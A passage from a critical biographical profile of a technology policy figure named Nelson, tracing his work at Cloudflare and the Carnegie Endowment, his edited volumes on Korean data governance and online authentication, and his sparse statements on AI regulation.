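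Government purchasing was not enough to change this. Nelson cited Vivek Kundra, among others, as a good buyer because he had moved thousands of city employees in Washington, DC, to Google's email and office software. Kundra became the federal government's chief information officer and told agencies to consider the cloud first. Nelson's favorite precedent was the Pentagon's choice of internet protocols, but in 2019 the Pentagon awarded a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft alone. It canceled the contract in 2021 after long litigation and later divided a replacement among four companies.

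The European Union eventually required cloud providers to help customers switch. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, also phases out the fees for leaving. A similar rule in the early 2010s would probably have done more good, because far fewer organizations were committed to a provider by then. In Nelson's favor, the industry grew very quickly under light regulation, and a law written in 2009 might well have regulated the wrong things.

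### Bloomberg Government and Microsoft

While at Georgetown, Nelson also advised industry. The trade association TechAmerica named him an academic member of its cloud policy commission, chaired by the chief executives of Salesforce and the cloud company VCE. He also became a research associate at the Leading Edge Forum, a research and advisory service of the technology company CSC. There he wrote *Conceal or Reveal?*, on how businesses could benefit from transparency, according to his biography at STM, a publishers' association. In an interview from this period, published by iTnews as *'People piece' next in internet evolution*, he said the internet was only a fifth of the way through its evolution. He expected organizations to rely more on new processes and encryption and less on firewalls, much as he had told the Brookings audience.

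He then joined Bloomberg Government, which sells information and analysis about federal policy, as a senior technology and telecommunications analyst. The exact dates are uncertain, but Technology Liberation Front listed him there, and still at Georgetown, in July 2013. He next became principal technology policy strategist in Microsoft's Technology Policy Group, although his 2009 essay had cast the company as the villain. He had left Microsoft by early 2015. No paper or testimony under his name has turned up from either job.

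### Cloudflare

In early 2015 Nelson joined Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack. The International Institute of Communications credits him with starting Cloudflare's global public policy office. He had been a trustee of the institute, so he probably supplied the wording, but the claim is believable for a policy job at a young company. He went on teaching at Georgetown as an adjunct, according to his Cloudflare author page.

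He also represented the company on the group that plans the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and nonprofits discuss the internet but don't negotiate treaties. In *What is Internet Governance and Why Does it Matter?* (2015), a Cloudflare post about that year's meeting, he divided the participants into "gardeners" and "foresters." Gardeners want to choose the technologies, business models and policies and pull out whatever doesn't belong, while foresters want a healthy ecosystem and let the market and users decide what grows.

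Nelson clearly sympathized with the foresters, but he admitted that they had the harder case to make, because gardeners could point to hate speech, poor privacy and people without access, while foresters could not say what their freedom would produce. He wrote that foresters also "abhor monocultures," but did not say what they should do when a few companies crowd out the rest, the problem he had set out to solve in 2009. The post was in line with the interests of Cloudflare, which serves websites across the world and gains from having fewer national rules to follow, but Nelson had been making similar arguments since his time with the Internet Society.

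In Cloudflare's *Will autocrats ever learn?* (2016), Nelson wrote about the Gambia, which had lost internet access for 39 hours around its presidential election. Yahya Jammeh, who had been in power for 22 years, lost to Adama Barrow, with 36.7% of the vote to Barrow's 45.5%. Nelson suggested that the blackout might have angered voters and cost Jammeh support. He compared it with Egypt in 2011, where people who could no longer protest online went into the streets. He argued that a shutdown might work when only a few percent of a population is online, but that it backfires once the internet is part of daily life for many.

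This theory is hopeful, but the evidence for it is thin. Fewer than 20% of Gambians were online, and the blackout began only the day before the vote, which left little time to change minds. Nelson also mentioned blocking in Uganda and Gabon, where the presidents stayed in office after the 2016 elections. His other objection, that a blackout prevents people from reporting fraud and violence, is stronger. After Kenya's election in December 2007, Kenyans could track attacks on an online map because their government had left the internet on.

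While he was at Cloudflare, Nelson and Courtney Radsch of the Committee to Protect Journalists also proposed a workshop for the forum. He left Cloudflare in February 2019, according to the Icebreaker Labs profile. That profile is the only source found for the month, and it is wrong about when he started at the Internet Society.

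## The Carnegie Endowment: Asian data policy, digital standards and AI, 2019 to 2026

Nelson next joined the Carnegie Endowment as a senior fellow and director of the Technology and International Affairs Program. He seems to have run the program from about December 2019 to June 2021, though those months are unconfirmed. According to *Internet, Privacy, Security, Identity*, a profile of him by the consultancy sparks & honey, the program helped decision-makers deal with digital technologies, biotechnology and AI. That describes its mission, but there is little record of what it did under him. In November 2020 Carnegie published a strategy for protecting the world's financial system against cyberattacks, but the Nelson among its authors is Arthur Nelson, a different person, whom Carnegie Endowment's *Arthur Nelson* lists as the program's co-director.

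Marjory Blumenthal was directing the program by 2022, when she appeared at an OECD event. She had earlier been executive director of the president's council of science advisers, within OSTP, according to OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal*. Nelson moved to Carnegie's Asia Program, where the International Institute of Communications lists him as a senior fellow. He later became a nonresident scholar, usually an outside affiliate rather than a full-time employee, and still held that position in August 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its profile of him does not mention his directorship.

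### Korea as a third way

Nelson's main work at Carnegie has been three volumes on Asian digital policy. He edited them with Evan Feigenbaum, a former State Department official who is the endowment's vice president for studies.

In their introduction to *The Korean Way With Data* (2021), which they edited, Feigenbaum and Nelson argued that countries such as South Korea and India were developing their own approaches to data governance, the rules on who may collect, use, share and move data. Many people in Washington around 2020 expected the world to split into an American and a Chinese sphere, each with its own rules for technology. Feigenbaum and Nelson thought Korea could offer "a third way," that of a democracy where the state has an important role alongside the market. Their best evidence came from the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where India and Indonesia, two democracies that Washington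 saw as partners, refused to sign an initiative on moving data across borders proposed by Japan's prime minister, Abe Shinzo.

The editors thanked the Korea Foundation, which promotes South Korea abroad on behalf of its government, for its "generous support" of the first volume. The foundation has an obvious interest in a book that presents Korea as a model. But the editors also criticized the country, most sharply for the fees its telecommunications regulator makes networks pay each other for carrying traffic. They argued that these fees favored the three largest operators and kept some cloud and content delivery services out of Korea. Nelson also wrote an afterword on the fees with Kyung Sin Park of Korea University. His position suited his former employer Cloudflare, which sells content delivery, but by his account Europe's national regulators had rejected a similar scheme too.

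The second volume, *Data Governance, Asian Alternatives*, came out in August 2022 and added India. Feigenbaum and Nelson (2024) wrote in the third volume, *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership*, that the second had rejected the idea of a stark contest between democracy and autocracy over technology. The third volume turned to technical standards and compared Korea with Malaysia, Japan and the United States. In her chapter, Dasom Lee found that Korea had often used national standards to protect its home market, and that its companies had more recently tried to shape international standards to be among the first to profit from them.

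There are clearly more than two models of data policy. The European Union has one, and Korea revised its data laws in 2020 partly to satisfy it. It is much harder to show that homegrown rules work well enough for other countries to copy. In the 2024 volume, Carnegie's Kenji Kushida describes how Japan's own standards isolated its market and made its companies less competitive abroad, so Japan now prefers to adopt international ones.

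The editors also overpraised Korea in places. In 2021 they suggested that other countries might copy its data backup rules, and wrote that Korea "may well show the way" on cybersecurity policy. The report card in the 2024 volume gives Korea an F for the security of government systems. In September 2025 a fire at a government data center in Daejeon took hundreds of public systems offline and destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

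### How Koreans prove who they are online

Korea tried several online authentication systems over twenty years, so the subject is a good test of the editors' case. Jang GyeHyun and Lim Jong-in of Korea University describe this history in the first volume's opening chapter.

Every Korean has a thirteen-digit resident registration number, which encodes the holder's birth date, sex and birthplace. In the early 2000s websites used it to identify their customers, and a 2003 survey found that 447 of 448 sites asked for it. A site could check that the digits were arithmetically valid, but not that the number belonged to the person typing it. Someone whose number leaked could not get a new one until the law changed in 2016. After a 2008 breach at the shopping site Auction exposed millions of customers' records, the government required large sites to offer an alternative, and in August 2012 it banned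 collecting the numbers online.

The official alternative was the I-PIN, a username and password issued by a credit bureau. The bureau then confirmed the user's identity to the website. The I-PIN required extra security steps that people found a nuisance. In 2015 hackers obtained 750,000 fraudulent I-PINs from the government-run version, and in response the government added an annual renewal and another authentication step. In one survey, the operators of almost 38% of the websites that offered the I-PIN said no visitor had used it in over a year. New registrations ended in 2018.

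Korea required a digital certificate for online banking, government services and payments above 300,000 won (about $265). A bank passed the customer's application to a certificate authority, which checked the customer's identity and issued the certificate. The customer stored the certificate as a file on a computer, together with a secret key. The customer approved a transfer by signing it with the key, and the bank checked with the authority that the certificate was valid.

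The design would have worked on any computer, but security companies built it with ActiveX, a Microsoft add-on that ran only in Internet Explorer on Windows. People with other browsers could not use their certificates, and smartphones made the problem worse. ActiveX also needed administrator access to the computer, which created new security holes. In 2014 President Park Geun-hye proposed ending the requirement for payments, and the requirement for online banking ended in 2015. The certificates and much of the old software stayed in use. Moon Jae-in promised in his 2017 presidential campaign to abolish the system, and since December 2020 Korea has accepted a mix of public and private certificates.

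Many Koreans came to rely on their mobile operators to identify themselves. A website asks the operator to confirm who someone is, the operator texts a code to that person's phone, and the person replies. Seven credit card companies began offering a similar service in 2018. The editors concluded that governments should accept the tools their citizens already use for banking and shopping.

The new services still depend on the old number, however. A credit bureau uses it to compute a code for each person, which is the same on every site, and the operator passes this code to the website. The website never sees the number, but companies that compare their records can still tell which accounts belong to the same person. The editors hoped for systems that would confirm a user's age or nationality without revealing who the user was, and this system does nearly the opposite. It also makes the phone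 companies a more attractive target for hackers. In April 2025 SK Telecom, the largest of them, disclosed a breach that exposed SIM card data for about 23 million subscribers.

Korea also tried to improve public debate by requiring large websites, from July 2007, to verify the identity of people who posted on their message boards. In one survey the share of malicious comments fell only from 15.8% to 13.9%. Another study found that the number of internet addresses behind the posts dropped from 2,585 in the ten days before the rule to 737 in the ten days after. Ten days is a short period, but a fall of that size suggests that the rule mostly drove people away. Google disabled uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site to avoid the rule, and Koreans got around this by changing their country setting. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012.

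The editors' summary differs from the chapter on two points. The editors blamed ActiveX for the limits of the I-PIN, while Jang and Lim describe ActiveX mainly as a problem with the certificates. The editors also wrote that it took "intervention by the president himself" to end both the use of registration numbers and the I-PIN, and concluded that presidential leadership can be a prerequisite of progress. In the chapter, data breaches and new laws ended the use of the numbers, and the I-PIN failed because few people wanted it. The presidents intervened over the certificates, which most of the public already wanted gone. This supports the weaker conclusion that a president can speed up a popular change.

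### Standards and "digital leadership"

Nelson's opening chapter for the 2024 volume focused on presidential leadership. He argued that digital policies often contradict each other because each agency pursues its own goal. For example, regulators tell companies to keep less data, then punish them for keeping data that the police demand. He wanted presidents and prime ministers to choose between such goals, and called this "digital leadership."

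He also wanted governments to stop asking for a single technical standard. He wrote that they should seek agreement on what responsible companies ought to achieve and let each company choose how. His model was NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists the problems an organization has to address and points to sources of help without imposing one set of standards. He had given similar advice in 2009, when he said governments should require cloud services to work together but not pick the standard.

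His examples show the weakness of relying on leaders. He praised India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, for devoting personal time to digital authentication and data protection. Later in the chapter, he named India alongside China as a model for fragmenting the internet, because both block hundreds of foreign apps and websites. For several years India also ordered more internet shutdowns than any other country, a practice Nelson had attacked while at Cloudflare. A determined leader can impose a bad policy as easily as a good one, and Nelson proposes no safeguard against this in the chapter.

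The volume grades each country on a list of problems that Nelson drew up. He gave the United States an A for connecting people to the internet, a C for encryption and an "incomplete" for data protection. He recalled that encryption was the first issue Gore assigned to his team in January 1993. Feigenbaum and Nelson acknowledged that Nelson graded more leniently than Byoung-il Oh, who assessed Korea, and warned readers not to compare countries by their grades.

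### What Nelson has said about AI

Nelson appears to have published little about AI, most of it in passing. The earliest statement found is from December 2018, when he was still at Cloudflare. Pew Research Center (2018) and Elon University had canvassed 979 people on how AI would affect human life by 2030. Nelson said that most media reports were about direct effects on people, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, "but we will see big improvements in infrastructure." He mentioned traffic, sewage treatment and supply chains. Cities and companies have since used machine learning for all three, mostly out of public view. The larger change so far has been the public's direct use of AI through chatbots, which he did not mention.

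Pew and Elon asked another group of experts in 2020 whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) does not name Nelson among its selected respondents, but he may have taken part, since many people answered anonymously. Elon ran a later canvassing from December 2025 to February 2026, described in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, but no essay by Nelson has turned up from it.

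In their August 2021 introduction, Nelson and Feigenbaum wrote that advances in AI, among other technologies, would make the free flow of data across borders "even more important." They called deepfakes, deceptive images and video made with machine learning, "of special concern," and suggested that Korea might use authentication to spot phony accounts that amplify disinformation. Image and video generators have since made deepfakes cheap and easy to produce. Authentication can expose phony accounts, but it doesn't stop real people from posting fake images. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch sexually explicit deepfakes.

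In his most direct statement on AI regulation, which opens his February 2024 chapter, Nelson wrote that Brussels and Washington were "drafting laws to fix AI" while neglecting "far more fundamental policy issues." He thought South Korea and India were taking a more comprehensive approach, which could put them in a better position to benefit from new technologies. AI is not on his own list of eleven problems, and his report card for the United States has no grade for AI regulation, though Oh added it to Korea's card and gave it a C.

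He had a point about priorities, since AI developers depend on data, and rules on privacy and cross-border transfers affect what they can use. But he did not explain what was wrong with the AI laws or why legislators could not work on both. He also urged politicians to adopt a motto from the Clinton White House, "First, do no harm." He was warning governments about careless regulation, not calling for caution in developing AI.

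The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, while the US Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. South Korea, one of his two examples of a better approach, passed an AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. India has so far relied on guidelines and existing laws.

In the same chapter, Nelson wrote that analyzing data with machine learning and other tools could "generate jobs and save lives" if privacy laws and business practices changed. He expected companies and governments to collect more and more sensitive data. As one option, he suggested requiring them to tell users what they collect, why, and how they protect it. He also mentioned data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together who may use it. Much of the conflict since then has instead been over the use of published books, articles and pictures to train AI models. His section on copyright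 discusses playing videos to friends over Zoom and does not mention AI training, although The New York Times had sued OpenAI over it two months earlier.

The introduction to the 2024 volume, which Nelson again wrote with Feigenbaum, links digital policy to military power. They write that countries that get digital policy right, including by supplying data for machine learning, will be the winners "in the global economy and on the battlefield." The introduction does not discuss what AI weapons should be allowed to do.

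No statement by Nelson has turned up on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risk from AI, or whether developers should release their models for anyone to download. He called himself "a pathological optimist" about technology in 2024, but he was contrasting technology with the politics that gets in its way, so the remark is little guide to his views on these questions.
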